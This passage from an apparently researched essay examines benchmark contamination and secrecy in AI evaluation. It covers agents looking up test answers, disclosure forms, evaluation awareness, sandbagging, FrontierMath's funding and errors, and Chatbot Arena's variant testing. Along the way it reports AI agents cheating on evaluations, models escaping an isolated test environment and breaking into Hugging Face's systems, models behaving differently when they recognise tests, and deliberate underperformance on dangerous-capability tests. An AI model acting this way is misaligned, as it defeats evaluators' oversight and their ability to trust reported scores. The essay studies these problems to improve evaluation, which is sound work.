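The obvious remedy is to limit internet access. CAISI announced in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* that it would run coding tests fully offline, but would let agents install software and visit approved sites during hacking tests. The agents had used the internet mostly to install software, but also to read documentation and consult a public database of factored numbers. Removing these resources can make a model look less capable than it would be with a real user, which is a serious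 error if the purpose is to find the upper limit of its abilities.

Evaluators can instead leave the web open and block known sources of answers, as Anthropic did for BrowseComp. A blocklist only stops models from reaching copies the evaluator knows about. Han and colleagues found signs of leaks from sources other than Hugging Face, and medical exam questions circulate widely on revision sites and forums.

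Wang and colleagues propose that all agents search the same closed collection of documents. This would make comparisons fairer, but the collection must not contain the sources of the test questions. One commercial agent, Valyu, seemed to search curated medical sources instead of the general web, and the researchers found no leaks in 100 MedQA questions. But Valyu's leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from articles in the PubMed database.

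Benchmark authors can make lookups harder by sharing solutions only on request. CAISI found that its reviewing models spotted shortcuts more reliably when they had the intended solution, so it wants authors to supply solutions in a format that software can read. Posting those files openly would let agents find the answers easily. But if authors share them only on request, somebody has to answer requests for years, and a critic who suspects an error in the key must ask permission to check it. Restricting access also doesn't remove copies already online.

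Transcript review doesn't require changing the test or limiting web access, but it takes a lot of work. The runs that Kouremetis and colleagues audited contained about 168,000 messages. A language model read each transcript first, but it tended to overlook evidence in transcripts with more than 100 messages. The team added a keyword search, had the model reconsider cases where the two disagreed, and sent the unresolved ones to a person. CAISI has several models review each transcript and combines their verdicts, because any single model sometimes makes mistakes.

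Clear instructions take much less effort. CAISI discovered that its Cybench instructions had never told models not to look up solutions, so some of the cheating it found broke no stated rule. It has since added such rules. Instructions are worth having, but eight of the 22 models that Kouremetis and colleagues tested still produced at least one flagged pass under the strongest warning. Angulo and colleagues do not count instructions as a control, because the evaluator would be relying on the system being tested to obey them.

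Cutting off the network isn't a guarantee either. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a hacking test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Angulo and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to monitor the boundary of the test environment separately. A model that can get past the boundary may also be able to alter its transcript.

### Reporting each run

The chemistry group can state when it published its test and whether it withheld any items, but it cannot promise that models won't look up the answers, because that depends on the model, harness and network settings each evaluator chooses. Angulo and colleagues conclude that evaluators should report this kind of contamination with every score, and they propose a form with four fields for doing so. The table shows how an evaluator might fill in the form after giving a model open web access for the chemistry test.

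| Field | What the evaluator records | Possible entry for the chemistry test |
|---|---|---|
| Strata | The number of items and the score, with uncertainty, for each important group of items | Separate scores for the 300 dangerous and 300 harmless requests |
| Elicitation budget | The harness and its version, the resources allowed, the number of attempts and how the evaluator combined them | Public harness, version 1.2; up to 20 searches per item; one attempt |
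| Contamination controls | "Controlled", "not controlled", "unknown" or "not applicable" for each of the five routes | Training on the items: unknown, because the company does not disclose its data. Lookup during the run: not controlled, because the web was open |
| Regeneration | Whether others can make fresh items by a published procedure | Writing instructions published; no fresh set yet |

The "unknown" option makes sense because an outsider usually can't inspect a company's training data, and requiring a definite answer would encourage guessing. An evaluator who chooses it should also say whether nobody could know the answer, nobody checked, or someone is keeping it confidential. For lookups, "unknown" will often mean that nobody checked, since evaluators normally have their own transcripts.

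Even the form's designers found the lookup entry difficult. One of their sample records marks lookups as controlled because the evaluator had turned the network off and reviewed the transcripts. Under their final rules, the entry should be "unknown" because nobody had monitored the boundary. The form also relies on honest reporting, since it can show that an answer is missing but not that an answer is false.

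Angulo and colleagues' audit of disclosure began with 41 documents, including companies' reports on their models, benchmark papers and third-party evaluations, and based its disclosure figures on 38 of them. In each one, two coders took the first capability score in the main text and rated what the document disclosed about it on eight points, covering the four fields and each of the five routes separately. Only 13% of the documents fully reported the elicitation budget. Lookups were possible in 21 of the evaluations, and only one of those documents fully reported the controls against them.

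The coders agreed poorly with one another. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Across the eight points, kappa ranged from 0.00 to 0.35, with a median of 0.21. When one coder rated some documents a second time, the two sets of ratings agreed far better, at 0.84.

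Kappa can be low even when coders mostly agree, if nearly every answer is the same. For one route, the coders gave the same rating 79% of the time, yet kappa was zero because almost no document mentioned that route. This doesn't explain the kappa of 0.24 for lookups, where the coders agreed only 55% of the time. A second measure for lookups, designed to handle lopsided answers, also fell below the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

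After receiving a clarification, the coders still had 18 disagreements about lookups, 10 of them over whether a lookup was possible in that evaluation. Angulo and colleagues have since written a rule for deciding this, but nobody has tested it. The form should be easier for evaluators who ran the evaluation themselves, because they know whether the network was on. They would still have to decide whether the model could reach the answers another way.

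## Does publication harm safety tests more than capability tests?

Publication probably does the most damage to tests of how a model behaves, such as whether it refuses dangerous requests. A model can learn to pass a published behaviour test without becoming much safer, and its developer may then release it. When publication distorts a test of dangerous abilities, it usually makes the model look more dangerous than it is, because the model has memorised the answers. Models often do worse on new safety prompts than on published ones, but researchers haven't shown how much of the difference comes from publication.

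### How a three-point error can decide a release

Suppose a company will release a chatbot only if it gives unsafe answers to fewer than 3% of dangerous requests. The chatbot's true rate is 5%. The company's safety training happened to include 60% of the prompts in a public test, and the chatbot now handles all of those safely. It still fails on 5% of the other 40%, so its measured rate is 0.4 × 5% = 2%, and it passes. If users send a million dangerous requests, the company will expect 20,000 unsafe answers and get 50,000.

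If a model scores 98% on a safety test when it should have scored 95%, the test misses three of every five failures. On a mathematics test, the same three-point error might lead a customer to buy a slightly worse model.

Under the earlier leakage formula, memorisation adds few points to the score of a model that is already good, but even a small gain matters when a decision depends on the failures. If a model has a true failure rate of *f*, and has memorised a share *c* of the prompts and always answers those safely, its measured failure rate is (1 − *c*)*f*. Memorising 60% of the test therefore hides 60% of the failures, whether *f* is 20% or 0.1%.

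Reporting the uncertainty doesn't solve the problem. With 300 dangerous prompts, a measured rate of 2% means six unsafe answers and a 95% interval of about 0.7% to 4.3%, which excludes the true rate of 5%. A cautious company would notice that the interval extends past its 3% limit and run more prompts. But 3,000 prompts with the same contamination would give an interval of roughly 1.5% to 2.6%, and the company would release the model with more confidence.

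This argument depends on what people do with a score, so it applies to some capability tests and not to every safety test. A hospital could harm patients by choosing a diagnostic model because of an inflated medical exam score, while many safety scores in academic papers never affect whether a model is released. A company can reduce the danger by not basing a release decision on any single test.

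### Learning the prompts or learning the behaviour

In the example, safety training fixed only the model's failures on the published prompts. Developers usually want it to do more. If it had also prevented half of the failures on prompts the model had never seen, the true failure rate would have fallen to 2.5%. The measured rate, 1%, would still have understated it, but the company would have been right to release the model.

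The best reason to think that public safety tests do some good is that developers can read the prompts their models fail. A developer who sees only that a model scored 95% on a secret test knows that something is wrong, but not what. After reading the failed prompts, the developer may discover that the model mishandles questions about one class of poisons, and can train it on that whole class. Practice prompts of the same kind could also reveal this, if someone wrote enough of them.

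One way to investigate whether such repairs carry over to new prompts is to write a new test that closely matches the old one. Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, did this for TruthfulQA, a public test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. They called the new test a retro-holdout, meaning a hidden test set created after the original is public. It covered one category of TruthfulQA, misconceptions, and people wrote it without help from language models.

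The team accepted the new set only after four checks had failed to distinguish it from the old one. Three language models that predated TruthfulQA did about equally well on both sets. People who saw two old items and one new one picked out the new one 31.3% of the time, when guessing would give 33.3%. A classifier trained to separate the sets was right 53.7% of the time, close to the 50% it would get by chance. The fourth check compared the meanings of the items using a language model's numerical representations of them.

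Some of the 20 models tested scored as much as 16 percentage points lower on the new items. GPT-3.5 lost 13.1 points, GPT-4 lost 11.1 and Mistral 7B lost 8.5. These models are now old, but few later studies have matched their new items to the old ones so carefully. Haimes and colleagues applied their checks to GSM1k, the private version of the GSM8K arithmetic test, and found evidence that its problems were distinguishable from the originals.

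Their own sets may not have been perfectly matched in difficulty either. For one of the three older models, scores on the sets differed by 3.3 points, with a margin of error of 8 points. All three models were weak, so testing them might also have missed a difference in difficulty that only affects stronger models. A hidden difference of a few points is plausible but unlikely to account for all 16 points.

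The result is also hard to apply to refusal tests because TruthfulQA partly measures whether a model knows that popular beliefs are false. TruthfulQA also includes items selected because they fooled an early version of GPT-3. The team had to leave these out because that version was no longer available for selecting new ones.

In *AIR-BENCH Live*, Naphade and colleagues (2026) made a comparison closer to the chemistry test. They gave 14 models two sets of harmful requests, the public AIR-BENCH 2024 prompts and a newly written set. A model scored 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer and 0 for full compliance. The table shows five models' average scores on the English prompts.

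| Model | Public 2024 prompts | New prompts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.91 | +0.01 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.81 | 0.62 | −0.19 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.74 | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.70 | 0.61 | −0.09 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.69 | 0.49 | −0.20 |

Across all 14 models, the average score fell by 0.06. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored a perfect 1.00 on both sets, but their providers' filters blocked every new prompt before it reached the model. Among the other 12, the average score fell by about 0.07. Changes of 0.02 could easily be due to chance, because the new English set had only about 670 prompts.

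The new prompts also changed the models' ranking. Kimi K2 looked safer than Grok 4.3 on the public prompts and less safe on the new ones. A buyer who used the public safety scores only to choose between these two models could therefore have chosen wrongly. When researchers rebuilt ImageNet, by contrast, the ranking hardly changed.

The drops could have causes other than publication, because the new prompts differ from the old ones in style and the team meant them to be more challenging. Llama 3 8B provides a rough check because Meta released it in April 2024, about three months before AIR-BENCH 2024 appeared, and so could not have trained it on the published benchmark. Its score still fell by 0.09, so the new prompts seem to be harder in themselves, at least for some models. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.2 lost about 0.1 more than Llama did. Learning from public prompts might explain that extra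 loss, but a comparison with one older model is weak evidence.

Safety filters, which screen requests before they reach a chatbot, can show much larger drops. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) found that the filter with the best score on public prompts fell from 91.0% accuracy to 33.8% on 145 new ones. However, the new prompts were subtler, and Young does not claim to have proved contamination.

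Narrow training can also occur when a model has seen very little of the test. *PsychoSafe* (2026) trained models to give psychologically informed refusals. The training looked successful on SORRY-Bench, a public test built from 440 basic prompts, where one of the resulting models complied with almost none of the harmful requests. But on XSTest, which includes 200 unsafe prompts worded similarly to harmless ones, a model with the new training refused only 17% of the unsafe prompts, compared with 59% for the original model.

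Only 37 of the 440 SORRY-Bench prompts (8%) were in the training data, too few for memorisation alone to explain a near-perfect score. They were there because the test and the training data both drew on public safety datasets. The model had apparently learnt to refuse the kinds of request common in such datasets, and it would probably have done so even if SORRY-Bench had been secret. XSTest is public too, so publication cannot explain why the model did well on one test and badly on the other.

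There is fairly good evidence that models can learn a test's style without learning the behaviour it tests for. The evidence that publication causes this is weaker, though publication surely makes it easier. A model can also do as well on new prompts as on public ones, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did.

### Do models recognise the tests they have read about?

Another argument concerns evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. The web contains benchmarks, papers about them and discussions of both, so a model may learn from its training data what a safety test looks like. It might then behave better during a test than with users.

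Publication harms tests in this way only if it helps models recognise them and recognition changes the models' answers. Researchers have good evidence that models recognise many tests and some evidence that hints of a test change their answers, but they know very little about whether publication helps models recognise tests.

Studies of test recognition usually report AUROC, the chance that a model (or a classifier reading the model's internal activity) will rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen ordinary conversation. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

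*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. The full collection had 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of ordinary use. AUROC ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each commercial family, the newest model scored highest. The team treats these figures as an upper bound, because a model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it otherwise.

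Open models, which anyone can download, seem to be worse at this. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 of them, with up to 32 billion parameters. Twenty-four did better than chance, and the best scored 0.714.

Researchers can also look inside a model for signs that it recognizes tests. They record its internal activity on tests and on ordinary prompts, then fit a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to separate the two. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) did this for 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. They reported that the signal grows predictably with model size. But they had excluded the Qwen models, which did not show the same growth, and this makes the pattern less convincing. They suggested that Qwen's earlier exposure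 to benchmarks might explain the difference, but did not test this.

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found the same kind of signal in all six open models they examined, with the probe scoring above 0.7 at each model's best layer. Yet when the models took part of an honesty benchmark, at least 93.9% of each model's outputs showed no sign of evaluation awareness. Reading transcripts can therefore miss much of what the probe detects. Such signs may be far more common in the outputs of commercial models. Li and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training.

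Heidari and colleagues also found the signal in earlier versions of two of their models, from before the developers had trained them to act as assistants. The models might have picked it up from web pages about benchmarks. A simpler explanation is that a school arithmetic problem looks different from a chat message, and any good model of text will distinguish them.

### Memory and format

A model can recognise a test because it remembers that test, or because the prompt has the form that tests usually have. Keeping the test's items private should prevent the model from remembering them, but the model could still recognise a multiple-choice question as a test.

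Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated format from purpose in one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. She trained a probe in the usual way, on benchmark questions and casual user requests, then put ordinary user requests into a benchmark's format, for instance as multiple-choice questions. The probe classified 94.5% of these reformatted requests as tests, but none of a set of conversational test items, so it had evidently learnt to detect the format.

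Devbunova then trained a new probe on all four combinations of format and purpose. This probe labelled only 7.2% of the reformatted user requests as tests and identified all the conversational test items. The model's activity therefore contains some information beyond format, but that information may not be about testing. All the conversational test items came from a single dataset, so the probe could have learnt to recognise that dataset's style.

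Neither probe labelled any prompt from AdvBench or HarmBench, two public sets of harmful requests, as a test. The model may have read these sets in training, but if it recognised them, the probes did not detect it. A plain harmful request has no multiple-choice layout to identify it as a test. The result is mildly reassuring for the chemistry test, whose items are also ordinary messages, although a small model from 2024 is weak evidence about today's best models.

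Nayan and colleagues used the same four-way design on their open models, and the best AUROC fell to 0.622. One version of Gemma 2 dropped from 0.676 to 0.508, barely better than guessing, because much of its earlier success had come from format.

Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, had six small models explain why they thought a prompt was or wasn't a test, then used a larger model to sort the explanations. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the reasons concerned format or artificial-looking details, such as invented website names. Memory of known benchmarks and reasoning about the prompt's purpose each typically accounted for less than 3%. In models with around 12 billion parameters, format and artificial details accounted for about 60%, and memory and reasoning together for about 35%.

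If the trend continues, memory might matter a good deal in the largest models. But the 35% combines memory with reasoning about purpose, and a model can reason about the purpose of a test it has never seen. The explanations may also be wrong, because a model's written account of its decision need not match how it made the decision.

None of these studies isolates publication as a cause. They compare public benchmarks with ordinary conversations, which differ in many ways besides publication. A better experiment would compare published and unpublished items that the same people wrote by the same method, using models from before and after the release. If the newer models recognised the published items more often than the unpublished ones, and the older models did not, publication would be the likely reason. A retro-holdout would provide suitable items. Researchers could also train two models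 in the same way, except that only one would be given papers describing a particular test.

The clearest example is still BrowseComp, which Claude Opus 4.6 twice identified while taking it. The model could hardly have done so if nobody had described the benchmark publicly.

Private tests are probably easy to recognise too, because they tend to use familiar formats, such as a multiple-choice exam or a fictional company with three employees and a password that is too easy to find. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess the alignment of a leading commercial model because the model's output so often included remarks that it was being tested. If that evaluator's tests were private, the case would show that secrecy is not enough to prevent models from recognising tests, but Heidari and colleagues do not specify whether they were.

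### Does recognition make models look safer?

A model that recognises a safety test may become more careful or less careful. Li and colleagues point out that it might behave badly because it has concluded that actions in a simulation have no consequences. The test would then make the model look more dangerous than it is.

Nayan and colleagues gave 35 open models 200 harmful requests from HarmBench. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests, but with 13.2% when the prompt also stated that a grader would assess the answer. This fits the worry that models behave better when they are being tested.

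But when the prompt stated that the situation was real, compliance fell further, to 12.2%. If models were only performing for graders, that statement should have raised compliance. Perhaps any added sentence about the stakes makes a model more careful. These effects also come from explicit statements, and a model that only suspects a test might react less.

So this argument against publication remains speculative. A developer who wants realistic results will probably gain more by making test prompts look like ordinary use than by keeping obvious test prompts secret.

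### Questions that could help someone do harm

Some safety tests are risky to publish even if no model ever reads them. To find out whether a model could help someone make a weapon, evaluators may need to write questions about difficult steps in the process, along with correct answers. Even without the answers, a reader might learn from the questions which steps experts consider critical.

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a 2024 test of dangerous knowledge with 3,668 multiple-choice questions. The questions cover biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, according to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025). WMDP's developers removed sensitive material and published the rest. Haimes and colleagues list it as a notable exception to the habit of releasing all of a benchmark's data.

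The Virology Capabilities Test, from 2025, has 322 questions, some with images, about solving practical problems in virology laboratories. Its developers restrict access to the questions. They reported that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%.

WMDP's filtering lets any researcher use the test, check the answer key and compare models, but it also means the public questions only approximate the knowledge people are worried about. If filtering removes the most dangerous questions, it also removes the most informative ones. A model that does well on the public questions probably knows more of the dangerous material than one that does badly, but nobody can confirm this from those questions alone.

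The Virology Capabilities Test could keep such questions because not every item had to be safe for strangers to read. But someone who doubts that o3 outperformed the experts can't read all the questions to check whether some were ambiguous or unfair to people.

Filtering makes sense when a harmless question can replace a dangerous one, as it sometimes can with textbook knowledge. It works less well for practical skill, because a realistic question about why an experiment failed may help someone run that experiment.

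Publication adds little risk if the content is already easy to find. Many of the Cybench hacking exercises already had solutions on the web, so hiding the benchmark would have kept little from a criminal. SafeBench's case-by-case exception for dangerous capabilities was sensible because the risk depends on the items in a benchmark, not on whether someone calls it a safety test.

### When contamination makes a model look dangerous

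Most of the reasoning about false reassurance reverses for tests of dangerous knowledge, because memorised answers make a model look more dangerous than it is. Suppose a company adds strict safeguards to any model that scores 50% or more on a test like WMDP. A model's true score is 40%, but it has memorised a quarter of the answers and gets 95% of those right. Its measured score is 0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 95%, or about 54%, so the company adds safeguards the model did not need.

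This mistake is usually less serious than releasing a dangerous model, but it still does harm. Customers and legitimate researchers lose access to useful functions, and the company spends money on protection when it could have used that money elsewhere. Contamination also makes a real warning easier to dismiss. If a later model scores 70% because it is much more capable, a manager who wants to release it can attribute the score to the public answer key.

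Publishing a test of dangerous capabilities can also make a model look safer than it is. Li and colleagues cite earlier work on sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in which researchers got models to do badly on such tests by instructing them to, and trained others to hide particular abilities. These experiments show that models can underperform selectively, but not that they often do so unprompted. A model that had memorised the published questions could fail exactly those and still help a user with similar ones. Keeping the test secret would make that harder, though a model could still recognise a question about pathogens by its subject.

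A developer can produce the same result without the model acting strategically. WMDP is also meant for research on unlearning, or training a model to lose hazardous knowledge. If the training suppresses answers to the published questions but leaves the surrounding knowledge intact, the score will fall while the danger remains. This is the narrow training problem again, and here it leads to a premature release.

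New questions of equal difficulty can help distinguish these cases. A model that has memorised the public answers should do worse on the new questions, whereas a model that has learnt to fail or avoid the public ones should do better. The comparison won't reveal deliberate failure if the model recognises the new questions as a test and fails them too.

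## What is lost when a test is kept secret?

Secrecy makes a test's mistakes harder to find, and it gives whoever holds the test control over who takes it and which results the public sees. FrontierMath, a mostly private mathematics test, had been in use for 19 months when its makers announced that they had dealt with errors in 42% of its problems. Audits and published methods address many of the objections to secrecy, but outsiders still can't rerun the test to check a disputed score, and a developer can't get a score at all if the holder refuses to test its models.

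### Trusting whoever holds the test

Suppose the chemistry group hides all 600 items and reports that a company's model refused only 80% of the dangerous requests. The company suspects that the judge model marked some polite refusals as compliance. If the test were public, the company's engineers could rerun the items and point to any misjudged replies, but because it is secret, they have to ask the group to recheck its own work. Nobody outside the group can tell whether the 300 dangerous requests cover many kinds of danger or mostly one class of poison. If the model scores 90% a year later, outsiders will also struggle to explain the change. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) acknowledges this drawback even while arguing for sealed exams.

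Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues object in *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) that private benchmarks "shift epistemic authority to the curator". The curator alone decides who may take the test, when the tasks change and how to score them. The test also lasts only as long as the curator has the money and patience to run it.

A curator can favour a model without writing any bad items. Wohnig and colleagues imagine two models that each solve half of a large pool of tasks. If the curator builds the test only from tasks that the first model solves and the second fails, the first will score 100% and the second 0%. An auditor who read every item would find nothing wrong, because the bias lies in how the curator chose them. They make a milder complaint about Humanity's Last Exam, whose organizers kept only questions that five chosen models had all failed, which puts those five at a disadvantage against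 any newcomer. People can allow for that bias if they know the selection rule, so a secret test needs a public record of how the curator chose its items.

### Who paid for FrontierMath

Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians wrote its problems, which typically take a specialist several hours each, and Epoch AI kept nearly all of them unpublished. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that the public learnt of OpenAI's funding for the test only when the company announced a record score on it.

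Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly. It asked before FrontierMath launched in November and received permission before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December. Epoch AI then disclosed the funding, but did not disclose until January 2025 that OpenAI owned the problems and had their solutions. The agreement had allowed Epoch AI to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but many of them did not know.

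None of this shows that OpenAI trained on the problems, and Epoch AI's staff said the company had agreed verbally not to. But a company can gain from a test without training on it, for instance by using the scores to choose between versions of a model. OpenAI's rivals could not do the same, and for a time they did not know that OpenAI owned the test. If the problems had been public, every company would at least have had the same access.

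Epoch AI's remedy was a holdout, a group of problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. If OpenAI's models did much better on the problems whose solutions it had, access to the answers might be the reason. Epoch AI was still finalizing the holdout when it explained the agreement, so it could not yet have checked the o3 record this way. The table, based on Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, shows how the private problems were later divided and how an OpenAI model performed on them. Tier 4 contains the hardest problems.

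| | Problems whose solutions OpenAI has | Problems whose solutions it lacks | GPT-5.4 Pro's score where OpenAI has the solutions | Its score where OpenAI lacks them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 237 | 53 | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4 | 28 | 20 | 25% | 55% |

Epoch AI notes that neither difference is statistically significant, but 53 problems are enough to detect only a large advantage. The 95% interval around the ten-point gap in Tiers 1–3 runs from about −5 to 25 points, so the result is compatible with either no advantage or a large one.

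The held-out problems in Tier 4 may be easier than the others. GPT-5.2 Pro, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 50% of them and 18% of the others, which Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* described as "no evidence of over-fitting". That is fair, but if the held-out problems are easier, that could also hide an unfair gain on the others. A better check would be to compare the gap between scores on the two sets for OpenAI's models with the same gap for other companies' models. Epoch AI can do this because its agreement lets it test any model and publish the results.

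However, it cannot show the commissioned problems or answers to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. An independent auditor would therefore need OpenAI's consent for an audit that might call OpenAI's own scores into question.

Difficult tests are expensive, and Epoch AI approached several potential funders before OpenAI paid for this one. Epoch AI has since promised to tell contributors about sponsors and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly. That would prevent the concealment, which was the least defensible part of the arrangement, but a company could still own a test that ranks its competitors.

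### Errors in 42% of the problems

When Epoch AI released FrontierMath, it estimated that 7% of the problems had an ambiguous question, a wrong answer or a mistake in the checking program. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) put the rate of known uncorrected errors at 2%. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were valid.

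Epoch AI released a corrected version on 12 June 2026. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12, a total of 147 out of 350, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Some corrections may not have changed any model's score, but the total was six times the original estimate.

The errors also affected the conclusions people drew from the test. In the October analysis, Epoch AI pooled well over a hundred runs by different models and found that 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 had been solved at least once. It cautiously assumed that 10% of the problems were faulty and judged that another 20% were probably out of reach for the models of the time. But if a third had fatal errors, that would be about 97 problems, enough to account for most of the 125 that no model had solved. The test may therefore have made the models look less capable than they were.

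Secrecy was only partly to blame for the mistakes. OpenAI's audit found faults in at least 16% of SWE-bench Verified, although anyone could have read that benchmark. Few readers can check a problem that takes a specialist days, and Epoch AI eventually found the mistakes in its own test without publishing it. But secrecy made everyone else depend on Epoch AI and its funder to look for mistakes, because a company that can't see the problems doesn't know when to dispute its score. While testing GPT-5.2 Pro, for example, Epoch AI discovered faults in two problems that had unfairly lowered several models' scores.

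More readers might also have caught subtler flaws. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known about the preprint, but another mathematician in the field might have.

According to backlist's news digest *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, the corrections raised scores and left the ranking of models broadly similar. As with the older image benchmarks, a stable ranking doesn't help when a decision depends on the score itself.

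### The 27 variants on Chatbot Arena

A leaderboard's operator can have a similar kind of control even when the public writes the questions. On Chatbot Arena, which began in 2023, a visitor types a prompt, receives answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The operator converts these votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each model *i* a positive strength π*ᵢ* and sets the chance that *i* beats *j* at

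π*ᵢ* / (π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ*).

On the usual scale for these scores, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the votes. Visitors could see the ranking, but not how many unreleased models a company had tested before choosing one to publish.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, using data on 2 million contests that covered 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find unreleased models, they collected about 5,800 contests from the site and asked the anonymous models which company or laboratory had made them. They traced 27 variants to Meta, just before it released Llama 4, and 10 to Google, but none to academic laboratories. These counts are approximate because a model's answer about its maker can be wrong.

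Publishing only the best score from 20 equally good variants inflates the result by about 1.9 standard deviations of the variants' scores, just as trying 20 harness settings does. Singh and colleagues simulated this effect, but they report two figures that are hard to reconcile: a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants in the text, and about 100 points from 10 variants in a summary. The first implies a standard deviation of about 27 points and the second about 65.

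Arena, which runs the leaderboard, reasonably objected that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily, so the simulation could not show the size of the real effect. Its own estimate was a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in.

Singh and colleagues also ran an experiment on the real site, submitting two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena correctly pointed out that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise, but a company allowed to discard the lower score benefits from that noise. Two versions that did differ scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

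Arena argues that fresh votes remove the part of a score that was luck and leave a real difference between variants, and that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. This is a better argument than the one about overlapping margins. Fresh votes do correct for luck if enough of them arrive after release, but they don't correct for unequal opportunity, because a company that tests 27 variants can learn much more about what voters like than a laboratory that submits one. Arena answered that any provider could submit as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that the policy had been public since March 2024.

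Companies whose models take part also receive the visitors' prompts. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. This data is useful because prompts recur. In January, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" estimated the value of Arena data by training three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model that differed only in how much of the training mix came from Arena. It compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena prompts on which a language model judges the answers. The version without Arena data won 23.5% of the time, the version with 30% won 42.7%, and the version with 70% won 49.9%. Scores on MMLU, the exam benchmark, fell slightly, which suggests that the models had learnt to please Arena's users and not to do better generally.

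Arena objected that ArenaHard is not the live leaderboard and involves no human votes. The 112% figure therefore does not measure a gain in Arena score, although ArenaHard results have correlated closely with the leaderboard's. The experiment also doesn't show that any company trained on Arena data this way.

Arena and the researchers disagree less than it seems about open models' share of the leaderboard. Arena accused the researchers of putting it at 8.8%, when Arena's own statistics gave 40.9%. The paper counts fully open-source models (8.9% of the data) separately from those with only downloadable weights (29.7%), and together they make up 38.6%, close to Arena's figure. Both sides have interests in the dispute, and many of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

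Arena accepted some of the criticism. It promised to mark retired models clearly and, if a company had tested more than ten variants at once, to label the score provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. It had already begun changing its rules in April 2025, after Meta's ranked Llama 4 model turned out to be a version customized to appeal to voters, according to a statement quoted in Willison (2025). Arena's April 2026 policy requires providers to confirm in writing that the model they test is the one they will release.

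That rule prevents a company from swapping models, but doesn't reveal the scores of variants it tested and dropped. Singh and colleagues want every score published permanently, with a limit of, say, three private variants per company at a time. A secret safety test could easily adopt both rules, because publishing models' names and scores doesn't reveal any test items.

### Small laboratories and foreign developers

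A holder who wants to protect a test has reason to be selective about whom it tests. A company can read the test items an evaluator sends to its servers. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a privacy test for AI agents that operate a computer screen, therefore rules out private testing unless the provider can adequately guarantee that it will not keep or misuse the data. A large company can sign a contract to that effect, but the holder has less reason to rely on the same promise from a student who runs a model on a university machine.

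A developer's nationality may matter too. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that it ran DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model, on the servers of another company, Fireworks, "for data security", after checking on public benchmarks that the model did equally well on Fireworks. This was sensible, but it worked only because DeepSeek lets others host its models. A foreign developer that kept its model private would have needed Epoch AI to trust it with the problems. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) proposes using secure enclaves, which might remove this obstacle.

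Academics who can get a score on a secret test still lose frequent, detailed feedback. A researcher trying out a new training method may want to test it every day and read each failure, but a secret test will usually give her one total after a wait. Public practice items meet most of that need, but they don't help if a customer or a journal wants the official score. Wohnig and colleagues suggest modest fees plus public funding for academics who need one, though the test's holder would still decide who gets access.

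### Audits, published methods and PeerBench

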